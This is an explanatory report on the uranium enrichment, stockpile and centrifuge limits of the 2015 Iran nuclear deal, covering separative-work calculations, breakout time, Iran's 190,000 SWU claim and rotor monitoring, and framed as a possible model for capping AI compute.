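# Centrifuge, enrichment and stockpile limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, and their use as a model for limiting AI compute

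## Uranium enrichment, separative work and breakout time

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Iran concluded it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The deal restricted the number and models of machines Iran could use to enrich uranium, how far and where it could enrich, how much enriched uranium it could keep, and what its heavy-water reactor could produce. The negotiators set the uranium limits together so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The design is still of interest, partly because compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, also comes from machines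 that outsiders can in principle count and cap.

### Enrichment, centrifuges and tails

Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. About 0.7 percent of it is U-235, which splits easily and can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238, which cannot sustain one alone. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, and the percentage reached is the enrichment level. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent or more.

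The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to sort them by weight. As the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the usual method is to convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into a centrifuge, a cylinder that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in U-235. Operators therefore pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before and sends its depleted gas back a stage. A small stream of enriched product leaves one end. The much larger remainder is depleted uranium, or tails, which usually still contains 0.2 to 0.4 percent U-235.

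The same centrifuges, running on the same gas, can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Banning them would also have ended Iran's fuel production, so a deal that left Iran some enrichment had to rely on quantitative limits.

### How much uranium and how much work

A mass balance gives the amount of uranium that a plant must feed in. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the feed (F kilograms) equals the product (P) plus the tails (T). The same holds for the U-235 alone. With f, p and t for the share of U-235 in the feed, the product and the tails:

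F = P + T

F × f = P × p + T × t

Solving the two equations together gives the feed for each kilogram of product:

F / P = (p − t) / (f − t)

Effort needs a measure of its own, because a tonne of gas can pass through a cascade and come out well sorted or barely sorted. The standard measure is the separative work unit (SWU). It rests on a value function, which assigns a number to any mixture according to how far the mixture is from an even blend:

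V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of U-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. The separative work in a task is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in, with the masses in kilograms of uranium:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

The separative work required depends only on the amount of product and the uranium-235 concentrations of the feed, product and tails, whatever technology the plant uses. A centrifuge's capacity is measured in separative work units (SWU) per year, and a plant's capacity is the sum of its centrifuges' capacities.

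Producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with tails of 0.3 percent, takes about 193 SWU. The mass balance gives (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg of feed, of which about 217 kg ends up as tails. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass, then subtracting the feed from the sum of the product and tails, gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU. Holdren calculates 202 SWU for uranium at 93 percent, using a rounded 0.7 percent for natural uranium.

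The operator chooses the tails level, which considerably affects how much work and feed are needed. At 0.4 percent, the same kilogram takes only about 170 SWU but 288 kg of feed. An operator with plenty of uranium but few centrifuges, or a state in a hurry, would leave more U-235 in the tails. This is partly why published estimates of the separative work needed for one bomb differ.

### Significant quantity and breakout time

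Arms-control calculations need a fixed amount of material to represent one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes and monitored Iran's compliance with the deal, defines such an amount in its *Safeguards Glossary*. It calls this a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20 percent U-235 or more, a significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235. The figure is a planning convention that allows for losses in manufacture, and a capable weapons state could make a bomb with less.

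About 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kg of U-235, or one significant quantity. Producing that much enriched uranium from natural uranium, at 193 SWU per kilogram, takes about 5,400 SWU and 6 tonnes of feed. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts world capacity in 2022 at 61.5 million SWU a year, enough to do this work in under an hour.

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium once it decided to do so. In the simplest estimate, it is the remaining separative work divided by the work the state's centrifuges can do in a year. Starting from partly enriched uranium shortens breakout time sharply, because most of the work goes into enriching natural uranium to the first few percent.

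Breakout time appeals to policymakers because it measures how long other states would have to respond. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, writes in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that it must cover both detection and action. He estimated that inspectors would notice an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran tried to hide the violation, laboratory analysis of samples from the plant would take at least two months, and a second round perhaps another month. If detection took three months, a six-month breakout time would leave three months to act, while a twelve-month one would leave nine.

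Breakout time covers only the production of enough enriched uranium gas for a weapon. A state would still have to turn the gas into metal, build the rest of the device and fit it to a missile. The IAEA's planning figure for converting highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal parts is one to three weeks, but that assumes the state already has the necessary facilities and has built and tested all the non-nuclear components. Estimates for the whole process are much longer. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), former US officials estimated about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build a bomb. A single untested weapon would also be of doubtful military use, and producing material for several would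 take longer.

Breakout time also doesn't measure intent. A country's capacity can change while its government's plans stay the same, so a short breakout time is a reason for concern but doesn't show how likely the government is to use that capacity. Estimates of Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six in the year after it began exceeding the deal's limits, yet the US State Department still judged in June 2020 that Iran was not working on a weapon.

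Breakout estimates cover only the plants that inspectors know about. For judging the deal, their most important omission is probably the covert route, or sneak-out, in which a state makes bomb material at undeclared sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would be more likely to use secret facilities if it decided to build a weapon. Heinonen also describes a mixed route, in which Iran would make low-enriched uranium at a known plant and finish enriching it at a small hidden one. A cap on declared centrifuges does little to prevent either, so the deal also needed inspections beyond the enrichment plants.

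### Iran's programme in 2013

Iran had two main enrichment sites, a large plant at Natanz and a smaller one at Fordow. Most of its centrifuges were first-generation IR-1s, which each deliver roughly 1 SWU a year or slightly less. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2013) lists 15,416 IR-1s in the main hall at Natanz, 2,710 at Fordow, and 1,008 of the more productive IR-2m model, also at Natanz, for a total of a little over 19,000. A pilot plant at Natanz held a few hundred more.

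Only about half of Iran's centrifuges were enriching uranium. Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann (2013), in *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*, counted about 8,700 running in the main hall. Another 696 at Fordow and 328 in the pilot plant were producing uranium at 20 percent, which Iran said it needed for research reactor fuel. The IR-2ms in the main hall had not yet enriched any uranium. Iran by then had 7,153 kg of UF6 at about 3.5 percent and 196 kg at 20 percent. Davenport and colleagues estimated that 240 to 250 kg of the 20 percent gas would be enough for one weapon if enriched further. Iran was making about 15 kg of it a month, but kept its stock below that amount by converting part of its output into oxide powder.

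Iran estimated that between late October 2012 and early August 2013, operators at Natanz fed in 24,946 kg of natural UF6 and produced about 2,253 kg of low-enriched UF6. If that product averaged 3.5 percent U-235, the formulas above give tails of about 0.43 percent and about 5,200 SWU of separative work, or about 0.7 SWU a year for each of the roughly 9,000 machines running. The total is nearly as much separative work as one significant quantity requires, though Natanz used all of it to make low-enriched uranium.

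Most estimates put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the negotiations bore fruit. The number depends heavily on its assumptions. *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, gives two to three months on the assumption that Iran used every installed centrifuge and its low-enriched stock, while a table in the same chapter has one to two. Heinonen's calculation, which he made shortly before the final deal, works from about 5,000 SWU per bomb and 1 SWU a year per IR-1:

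| Centrifuges in use | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from 3.5 percent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| About 9,000 IR-1s | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
| About 18,000 IR-1s | About 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |

Analysts also have to guess how fast Iran could rearrange its cascades for higher enrichment, how many centrifuges would break in the process, and how much material it would waste. Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium, so nobody could check those guesses, and Iran could not be sure of them either. The table still shows that the stockpile mattered about as much as the number of centrifuges. Halving the centrifuges roughly doubled the breakout time, and so did removing the low-enriched uranium.

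### From the interim agreement to the deal

The United Nations Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium in defiance of them. Iran negotiated with the council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and Germany, together with the EU's foreign policy chief. Diplomats call this group the P5+1 or the E3/EU+3. Hassan Rouhani became Iran's president in August 2013, promising to end the stand-off quickly so that sanctions would be lifted (Trend, 2013).

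Talks in Geneva that November produced an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action. The parties reached it on 24 November 2013, and it took effect on 20 January 2014, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014). It was a freeze with a partial rollback, for six months at a time and renewable by consent. Under the terms in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, Iran agreed:

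- to stop enriching above 5 percent, to keep half of its 20 percent uranium as oxide for research reactor fuel, and to dilute the 20 percent gas that remained;
- to install no more centrifuges, and to leave idle the ones that were not yet enriching;
- to make no further advances at its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, a possible source of plutonium, the other bomb material;
- to give inspectors daily access to Natanz and Fordow.

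In return, the other side paused its efforts to cut Iran's oil sales, suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and the car industry, let Iran bring home some of its money from abroad, and promised not to impose new nuclear-related sanctions.

Under the interim agreement, Iran diluted its 20 percent gas or converted it to oxide, as intended. The agreement did less to limit the low-enriched stock. Iran had agreed to convert its newly made low-enriched gas to oxide, but only once its conversion line was ready, and in the meantime it kept enriching at the usual rate. By late 2014 the stock of low-enriched gas had grown to 8,290 kg, the IAEA (2014) reported. Heinonen called this a "creep-out", a slow widening of what an agreement permits, and thought the final deal would have to guard against it.

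The parties had hoped to settle a final deal and start carrying it out within a year, but they did not reach one until July 2015. Under the interim text, the final deal would limit the scope and level of enrichment, enrichment capacity, where enrichment took place and stocks of enriched uranium, all "consistent with practical needs". The two sides had very different ideas of what those needs were.

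Iran wanted sanctions lifted, an internationally accepted enrichment programme of its own, and a path from temporary limits to a commercial industry. The six powers wanted confidence that the programme was peaceful, and time to react if it was not. The Obama administration expressed the second aim as a breakout time of about twelve months for the first ten years. Since Iran already knew how to build a weapon, the realistic goal was to make any attempt to build one slow and unattractive.

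The United States Institute of Peace's *The Final Deal* (2015) reproduces the final text, which reflects both sets of aims. Iran accepted tight limits for a fixed period, which it presented as the first stage of a "gradual evolution". Afterwards, the powers would treat it like any other member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties also agreed that the deal should set no precedent for any other state. They created a Joint Commission of their own members to settle questions of interpretation and left verification to the IAEA.

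The table below gives the main limits. The periods run from Implementation Day in January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, and the main sanctions were lifted. Some monitoring was to last longer, with 20 years for centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows and 25 years for uranium ore concentrate.

| What the deal limited | Number or rule | Place | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
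| Centrifuges enriching uranium | At most 5,060 IR-1s, in at most 30 cascades | Natanz, main plant | 10 years |
| Tests of advanced centrifuges with uranium | IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 only, in small numbers, with no build-up of enriched uranium; up to 30 machines each of the IR-6 and IR-8 after eight and a half years | Natanz, pilot plant | 10 years |
| Manufacture of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges | None at first; then up to 200 of each a year, without rotors until year 10 | Storage at Natanz | 8 years for the ban, 10 for the rotors |
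| Enrichment level | At most 3.67 percent | All of Iran | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | At most 300 kg of UF6 at up to 3.67 percent (about 203 kg of uranium), or the equivalent in other forms | All of Iran | 15 years |
| Sites for enrichment | One | Natanz | 15 years |
| Fordow | No uranium enrichment and no nuclear material; at most 1,044 IR-1s, idle or for making stable isotopes | Fordow | 15 years |
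| Heavy-water reactor | New design of at most 20 megawatts (thermal), with no weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation; all spent fuel to leave Iran | Arak | Lifetime of the reactor for the spent fuel |
| Other heavy-water reactors and excess heavy water | No new reactors; stock for Iran's own needs of about 130 tonnes, then 90 once the Arak reactor is running | All of Iran | 15 years |
| Reprocessing (separating plutonium from spent fuel) | None, apart from work on medical and industrial isotopes | All of Iran | 15 years |

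## Iran's claim that it needed 190,000 SWU

The limit of 5,060 centrifuges came out of a long argument over what "practical needs" meant in the interim agreement. The text, which the Arms Control Association reproduces, did not define the phrase but called for a "mutually defined" programme, so neither side could set the figure alone.

The six powers counted the reactors Iran had: a power reactor at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf, which Russia had completed and was fuelling, and a small research reactor in Tehran. According to Esfandiary and Tabatabai, the powers argued that foreign suppliers already provided all the fuel Iran required, while Iran's government thought that relying on them left the country exposed. Iran also counted reactors it had yet to build. In Al-Monitor's *How much nuclear power does Iran need* (2014), the former Iranian nuclear negotiator Hossein Mousavian argued that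 Iran's practical needs depended on its best long-term mix of energy sources, and cited a 1973 study that foresaw 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power.

Apart from fuel for power reactors, Iran needed little enrichment. *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2014) estimates that each new 10-megawatt research reactor would need about 1,500 SWU a year, and Iran spoke of building four or five. The heavy-water reactor at Arak would need another 750 to 3,000 if Iran converted it to enriched fuel. The Tehran reactor already had enough uranium for at least a decade. Even if Iran had built everything on its list, it would have needed roughly 10,000 SWU a year, about what its running centrifuges could supply. Only fuelling Bushehr or similar reactors could justify a much larger plant.

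### Khamenei's speech and Salehi's explanation

On 7 July 2014, thirteen days before the deadline for a final deal, Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, made the dispute public. According to Al-Monitor's *Chief of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization clarifies nuclear needs*, he told officials that the other side had started at 500 and 1,000 SWU and now wanted Iran to be satisfied with 10,000. He said Iran's own experts put the need at 190,000 SWU, and that this need might not arise for five years but was the country's "final need".

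Observers disagreed about what Khamenei meant to achieve. Diplomats told Reuters that the speech had surprised Iran's own delegation, and a Western intelligence analysis concluded that he wanted to deny his negotiators room to compromise. The Arms Control Association's *Tough Talk from Tehran* argued that the speech set no new red line, since Iranian officials had been saying much the same for weeks. The investigative journalist Gareth Porter noted that Khamenei had been vague about timing. In IPS's *Khamenei Remarks Show Both Sides Maneuvre on Enrichment* (2014), he suggested that Iran was preparing to hold its capacity steady for some years in return for growth later. Iran did end up waiting, but it also had to cut the number of centrifuges it was running by about half.

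Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, explained the figure the next day. The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014) quotes him as saying that Iran would need 190,000 SWU to secure Bushehr's annual fuel after its contract with Russia ended. Other Iranian statements put the end of that contract in 2021. He counted in SWU because the number of machines depended on the model. Iran would need about 60,000 centrifuges at 3 SWU a year each, 19,000 at 10 SWU, and fewer than 10,000 at 24 SWU, the capacity he gave for the latest generation. He told Iranian television that the total also covered the Tehran and Arak reactors, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Atomic Chief Outlines Country's Enrichment Need in TV Interview* (2014). Those two reactors would have added at most a few thousand SWU.

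### From SWU to "190,000 centrifuges"

Several outlets reported the figure as a number of centrifuges instead of SWU. The Reuters story *Iran's Supreme Leader calls for more enrichment capacity* (Moghtader and Dahl) reported that Khamenei said Iran needed "190,000 centrifuges". *Iran's supreme leader reveals demands in nuclear talks* (2014), an AFP story published by Capital FM, opened with the same claim, but the quotation further down gave the number without a unit. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Khamenei says Iran needs more uranium enrichment capacity* gave the figure in SWU.

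Khamenei's wording made it easy to confuse SWU with centrifuges. He had explained that 10,000 SWU was the output of about 10,000 of Iran's old centrifuges. Because the two numbers roughly match for that model, a reporter could carry the equivalence over to Khamenei's next sentence and misread 190,000 SWU as 190,000 centrifuges.

The conversion is inaccurate even for the IR-1. The IR-1s at Natanz were each achieving 0.7 SWU a year, so 190,000 SWU would take about 270,000 of them, and the two halls there had room for 50,000. With centrifuges that each achieved 10 SWU a year, Iran would need 19,000, about as many as it had already installed. The mistaken version therefore suggested a vast building programme, when Iran could in principle have reached its target by replacing old machines with better ones. In 2014 that was still a distant prospect, because only IR-1s were producing enriched uranium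 in quantity.

### The fuel for one reactor

Bushehr is a reactor of about 1,000 megawatts. Glaser and colleagues, using a figure from Iran's atomic energy organisation, give its annual fuel as 27 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. With tails of 0.3 percent, the mass balance gives 7.79 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of fuel, and 6.79 kg of tails. The value function is 3.085 for the fuel, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so each kilogram takes:

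3.08 + 39.16 − 37.91 = 4.33 SWU

Multiplied by 27,000 kg, that is about 117,000 SWU a year. Changing the tails, the fuel load or the enrichment level moves the answer a long way:

| Annual fuel | Tails | SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| 27 tonnes at 3.5 percent | 0.4 percent | 98,000 |
| 27 tonnes at 3.5 percent | 0.3 percent | 117,000 |
| 27 tonnes at 3.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 146,000 |
| 30 tonnes at 4 percent | 0.3 percent | 158,000 |
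| 30 tonnes at 4 percent | 0.2 percent | 196,000 |

Glaser and colleagues at Princeton, including Mousavian, estimated about 100,000 SWU. The nuclear analyst Hibbs also estimated about 100,000 SWU in *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr* (2014). The World Nuclear Association gives about 140,000 SWU for a typical reactor of this size at today's higher enrichment levels.

Iran's figure is at the top of the range. Salehi said Bushehr needed 30 tonnes of enriched uranium a year (Tasnim's *Iran Needs 30 Tons of Enriched Uranium A Year*). The Iran Primer's *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs* summarises a calculation of 190,738 SWU for the reactor, published by a quasi-official Iranian website. Reaching that figure requires no invented inputs, but it does assume a large fuel load, fairly rich fuel and very thorough extraction of the U-235, whereas Iran's centrifuges at the time were leaving more than 0.4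 percent U-235 in the tails. François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Tehran, put the need at 100,000 to 130,000 SWU and thought that different methods of calculation probably explained the gap (*When Negotiating With Iran, Mind the Russians*).

King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) found that the number was too high for Bushehr alone and much too low for the five to twenty reactors that Iranian officials talked about. By the arithmetic above, twenty reactors would need between 2 and 4 million SWU a year. The paper suggested that Khamenei might have been taking an opening position that he expected to be negotiated down. By world standards, 190,000 SWU is small, about 0.3 percent of global capacity in 2022.

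### Whether Iran had to make the fuel itself

The larger objection was that Bushehr didn't need Iranian uranium. Kimball and Davenport, in *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment*, pointed out that the expiring contract was only the first under a 1992 agreement between Russia and Iran. Its Article 5 commits Russia to supply finished fuel assemblies for the reactor's entire life. They thought Iran's needs could grow in 15 or 20 years, but only if it built new reactors and couldn't get foreign fuel for them.

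Iran also needed more than enriched uranium to make reactor fuel. Hibbs noted that it had no licence to make the Bushehr fuel assemblies, no access to their design data and no programme for checking their quality. Russia was unlikely to allow Iranian-made fuel into the reactor without safety assurances and liability cover. Iran would therefore have depended on Russian cooperation however large its enrichment plant was.

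Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, made a similar point about uranium supply in a 2014 paper for the Belfer Center. Bushehr needed 160 tonnes of natural uranium a year by Iran's own figures, but Iran's mines and mills produced about 70. The two sites he considered held about 1,000 tonnes of recoverable uranium, roughly six years' supply for one reactor. Iran would have to import the rest, and a country that cannot buy enrichment abroad will probably have trouble buying uranium too. Salehi later replied to this kind of argument, telling IRNA (2018) that 190,000 SWU would take 300 tonnes of uranium a year but that recent discoveries had improved Iran's position.

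Iran based its case on its experience with suppliers. It owned 10 percent of Eurodif, a European enrichment company with a plant in France, but never received the share of the output it expected. In 2009 it failed to obtain fuel for the Tehran reactor from abroad, and later made its own. According to the Iranian website, a cut in supply could cost the country $4 billion a year if it built twenty reactors. The website also stated that Iran was negotiating with Russia over making Bushehr fuel at home, and could do so legally by slightly altering existing designs.

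Iran's grievances were real, but they did not show that it needed 190,000 SWU. Heinonen observed that no nuclear utility had ever lost electricity generation because of an interruption of supply. If Iran still feared one, a reserve of finished Russian fuel would have protected Bushehr sooner than an enrichment plant, because Iran could not yet make its enriched uranium into fuel assemblies. Iran's political case was stronger. The country had endured sanctions and the deaths of some of its scientists over its enrichment programme, and its leaders could not easily accept that they had no use for it.

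### Why need and breakout time gave such different numbers

A year's fuel for one reactor weighs 27 tonnes, while one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium weighs about 28 kg. The fuel is much less enriched, but producing that much of it takes roughly twenty times as much separative work, or about 35 times by Iran's figures. A plant large enough to fuel Bushehr could therefore make enough material for a bomb in a small fraction of a year.

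The table below uses the 5,400 SWU needed for one significant quantity from natural uranium, and Glaser and colleagues' estimate of 1,500 SWU from uranium already enriched to 3.4 percent:

| Capacity (SWU a year) | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from 3.4 percent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13 months | 3.6 months |
| 10,000 | 6.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 100,000 | 20 days | 5 to 6 days |
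| 190,000 | 10 days | 3 days |

These times do not include reconnecting the cascades, for which Glaser and colleagues allow two weeks. At the larger capacities, those two weeks would be a substantial part of the total delay.

A one-year breakout time implied a ceiling of around 5,000 SWU, while Iran put its need at 190,000. Even the lower Princeton estimate of that need was about twenty times the ceiling, so a more accurate calculation of Bushehr's needs could not have closed the gap. Nicoullaud argued that when a bomb takes no more than 5,000 SWU, variations above 100,000 a year no longer matter for proliferation. According to Hibbs (2014) in *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr*, Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator, called anything above a few thousand first-generation centrifuges a "show-stopper".

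Porter argued that deep cuts in centrifuges were unnecessary, because Iran could lengthen its breakout time by getting rid of its low-enriched uranium. The table partly supports him. With 10,000 SWU a year and no stock, Iran would have needed about six and a half months to produce enough material for a bomb, which was just inside the range of six to twelve months then under discussion but well short of the year the Obama administration settled on.

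Iran would also have had to give up slowly accumulating a fuel load, the only way a small plant could supply Bushehr. Nicoullaud calculated that Iran, with about nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium in store, could build up a year's fuel in eight years at its existing capacity. But a year's fuel is 27 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, which is enough for about thirty bombs if enriched further.

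Hibbs objected to the measure because it leaves out the covert route that most states seeking nuclear weapons had taken. He thought the powers should allow more declared centrifuges in exchange for a longer agreement and fuller cooperation with inspectors.

### Leaving the question for later

The outside proposals mostly tried to bridge the gap by phasing in or postponing increases in Iran's capacity. Hibbs suggested starting at about 10,000 SWU a year and increasing the allowance gradually, with the enriched uranium going to Russia to be made into Bushehr fuel. Glaser and colleagues proposed holding capacity at its existing level for five years while Iran developed better centrifuges and stored their parts under IAEA supervision. Meanwhile, the parties would look for a way to put large-scale enrichment in a plant owned by several countries.

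American officials had a similar view but wanted a lower starting point. One told reporters in July 2014 that industrial-scale enrichment was not under consideration, but that Iran could decide for itself what to do after a long agreement ended.

The final deal followed that approach. Its text (German Federal Foreign Office, 2015) repeats the phrase "consistent with practical needs" but gives no estimate of fuel demand. Iran accepted less than 3 percent of the enrichment capacity Khamenei had asked for, with some growth after year 10 under a separate plan. It also accepted that the Russian fuel contract would run out years before Iran could enrich enough uranium to matter for Bushehr.

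Iran's leaders treated this as a postponement. In June 2018, a month after the United States left the deal, Khamenei ordered preparations for 190,000 SWU "in the framework provided by the JCPOA". A spokesman for the atomic energy organisation said that Iran had always meant to reach at least that level by the end of a 15-year plan, as The Iran Primer (2018) reports.

In the talks of February 2026, Iran again based its proposed programme on the reactors it planned to build, after a pause of several years. The reactor plan was probably too ambitious, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran*. US officials said the proposal would allow about five times the capacity in the 2015 deal, which would be some 25,000 SWU a year if they were counting from the deal's 5,060 IR-1s. They had offered Iran free nuclear fuel forever,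 and one called its refusal "a big tell" (New Kerala's *Iran's Secret Nuclear Plan* (2026)). The refusal is weak evidence that Iran wanted weapons, because a government that distrusted its suppliers would also have refused.

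## Counting centrifuges by model

For its first ten years, the deal limited Iran's enrichment capacity by the number of centrifuges of one model, allowing 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz. Another 1,044 IR-1s stayed at Fordow, for a total of 6,104 installed machines. Iran had about 19,500 before the deal, so it had to remove about two-thirds of them.

*Annex I*, which contains the deal's nuclear commitments and is published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also required the 30 cascades at Natanz to stay in their "current configurations". Iran had laid them out to make low-enriched uranium, and according to *Uranium* the layout was not optimised for weapons-grade material. If Iran had tried to make weapons-grade uranium there, it would probably have spent the first weeks repiping the cascades, in a plant that inspectors could enter every day.

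The limit of 5,060 centrifuges was a compromise, and the American side judged it by its effect on breakout time. Einhorn, the former US negotiator, had written in 2014 that a deal would limit the "number and type" of centrifuges to lengthen that time, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). Diplomats told the Associated Press that the United States had first asked Iran to run fewer than 2,000 centrifuges, and that by November 2014 it and its partners would accept as many as 4,500 (*US, Iran discussing nuclear talks compromise*, 2015). Iran wanted to keep nearly all of the roughly 10,000 it was running.

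In early 2015 the two sides discussed an alternative in which Iran would keep most of its machines but rearrange the cascades so that they produced less. Restoring the original piping could take months, and the IAEA would quickly report it. But experts warned that Iran could undo a cut in efficiency faster than a cut in the number of machines, and the final deal cut the number.

### Where the other 13,000 machines went

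Iran was allowed to store the centrifuges it removed instead of destroying them. It moved them to Hall B at Natanz, together with pipework and the electrical equipment that drove them, and the IAEA was to monitor the store continuously for 15 years. By Implementation Day, Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016).

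A stored IR-1 could leave Hall B only to replace a failed or damaged IR-1, one for one, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. Iran could make new IR-1s only if the reserve fell to 500, and then no faster than machines were breaking. In practice this came close to a ban on making IR-1s, because Iran had about 12,400 spares and nearly 12,000 machines would have had to fail first. That would have taken almost 1,200 failures a year for ten years, or about a fifth of the installed machines every year.

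Critics thought that letting Iran store its spare centrifuges was too lenient. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave them in storage during a breakout. *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a Brookings commentary by an official who had worked on the US fact sheet for the interim agreement, agreed that Iran would use them but replied that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes time. In its two fastest years, Iran had installed a little over 5,000 machines and then about 6,000, and carelessly installed centrifuges tend to break.

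Even at 500 a month, adding spare IR-1s would have cut Iran's breakout time from about 13 months to about nine, on the simple estimate from natural uranium. The roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges in storage mattered more than their number suggests. Each had achieved about 3.7 SWU a year in cascades, so reinstalling them would have raised capacity by nearly three-quarters. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimated that this would cut breakout time from twelve months to seven.

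The Brookings commentary nevertheless called destroying the IR-1s "the worst thing that we could do", because Iran would then have asked for a factory to replace broken machines, and a legitimate factory would have made secret production harder to spot. This is a good argument for keeping spare IR-1s but not the IR-2ms, since Iran was not running any IR-2ms that would need replacing. Iran kept them because it planned to reinstall them after year 10.

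Storage also protected the one-year margin only as long as Iran installed machines slowly. *Coming Up Short*, a set of rough breakout calculations by Strategic Simplicity, assumes that Iran can now install about six cascades a month, as it did in 2025, with centrifuges of around 6 SWU each. That would add about 6,000 SWU of capacity every month, more than the combined capacity of all 5,060 IR-1s.

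### Counting rotors and their materials

To guard against hidden plants, the deal also covered the production of rotor tubes, which spin inside every centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints that some rotors need. For 20 years, twice as long as the cap, Iran had to give the IAEA a full inventory of these parts and report every change. Inspectors could count and number each one, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare every site and all the equipment it used to make the parts, and let the IAEA monitor the equipment continuously.

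The Joint Commission extended this to raw materials in January 2016. Under the rules in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l'Agence* (2017), Iran had to keep rotor materials in dedicated stores under IAEA surveillance. Inspectors would check the specifications of imported material outside Iran and seal it until it reached the store. Iran could use its own material only after the IAEA had sampled it and kept it under control. Inspectors would also verify that Iran made rotors only from these monitored materials.

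With these records, the IAEA could compare the rotors Iran had made with the centrifuges it had installed, stored or broken. Missing rotors would have been a warning of a hidden plant. The main weakness was that the inventory began with Iran's own declaration, so inspectors might never have learned of rotors that Iran had made earlier and left out. The comparison also needed an unbroken record. In February 2021 the IAEA lost the ability to monitor centrifuge manufacturing, as Goldston notes, and outsiders no longer know how many centrifuges Iran has.

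### How much an IR-1 produces

On paper an IR-1 is a much better machine than it has ever been in Iran. Lewis (2006) took a plant of 48,000 machines with an output of 30 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, and divided the separative work among them:

3.64 SWU per kg × 30,000 kg ÷ 48,000 machines = 2.3 SWU a year

Arms Control Wonk (2010) lists an estimated maximum of 2.1 to 2.2 SWU for the Pakistani machine on which Iran based the IR-1, calculated with computer models developed in the US enrichment programme.

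Estimates based on IAEA data were much lower, and by February 2010 they had converged on roughly 0.5 to 1 SWU a year per machine, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010). In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) divided the plant's separative work by the number of machines receiving gas, for 14 periods between late 2007 and August 2011. The average ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 SWU. It stayed near 0.9 for much of 2010 but had dropped to 0.74 by the summer of 2011, when Iran needed about 1,000 more machines than a year earlier to make the same amount of enriched uranium. They suggested several possible causes, including ageing, poor manufacture and lasting damage from Stuxnet, malware that had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

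These averages are probably somewhat low, because they leave out about a tenth of the separative work, which went into gas that operators dumped from faulty cascades, and because some of the machines counted may not have been enriching. By 2014, 10,200 operating IR-1s had a capacity of about 9,400 SWU, or 0.92 each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Inflexibility on Enrichment a Barrier to Progress on Nuclear Deal*.

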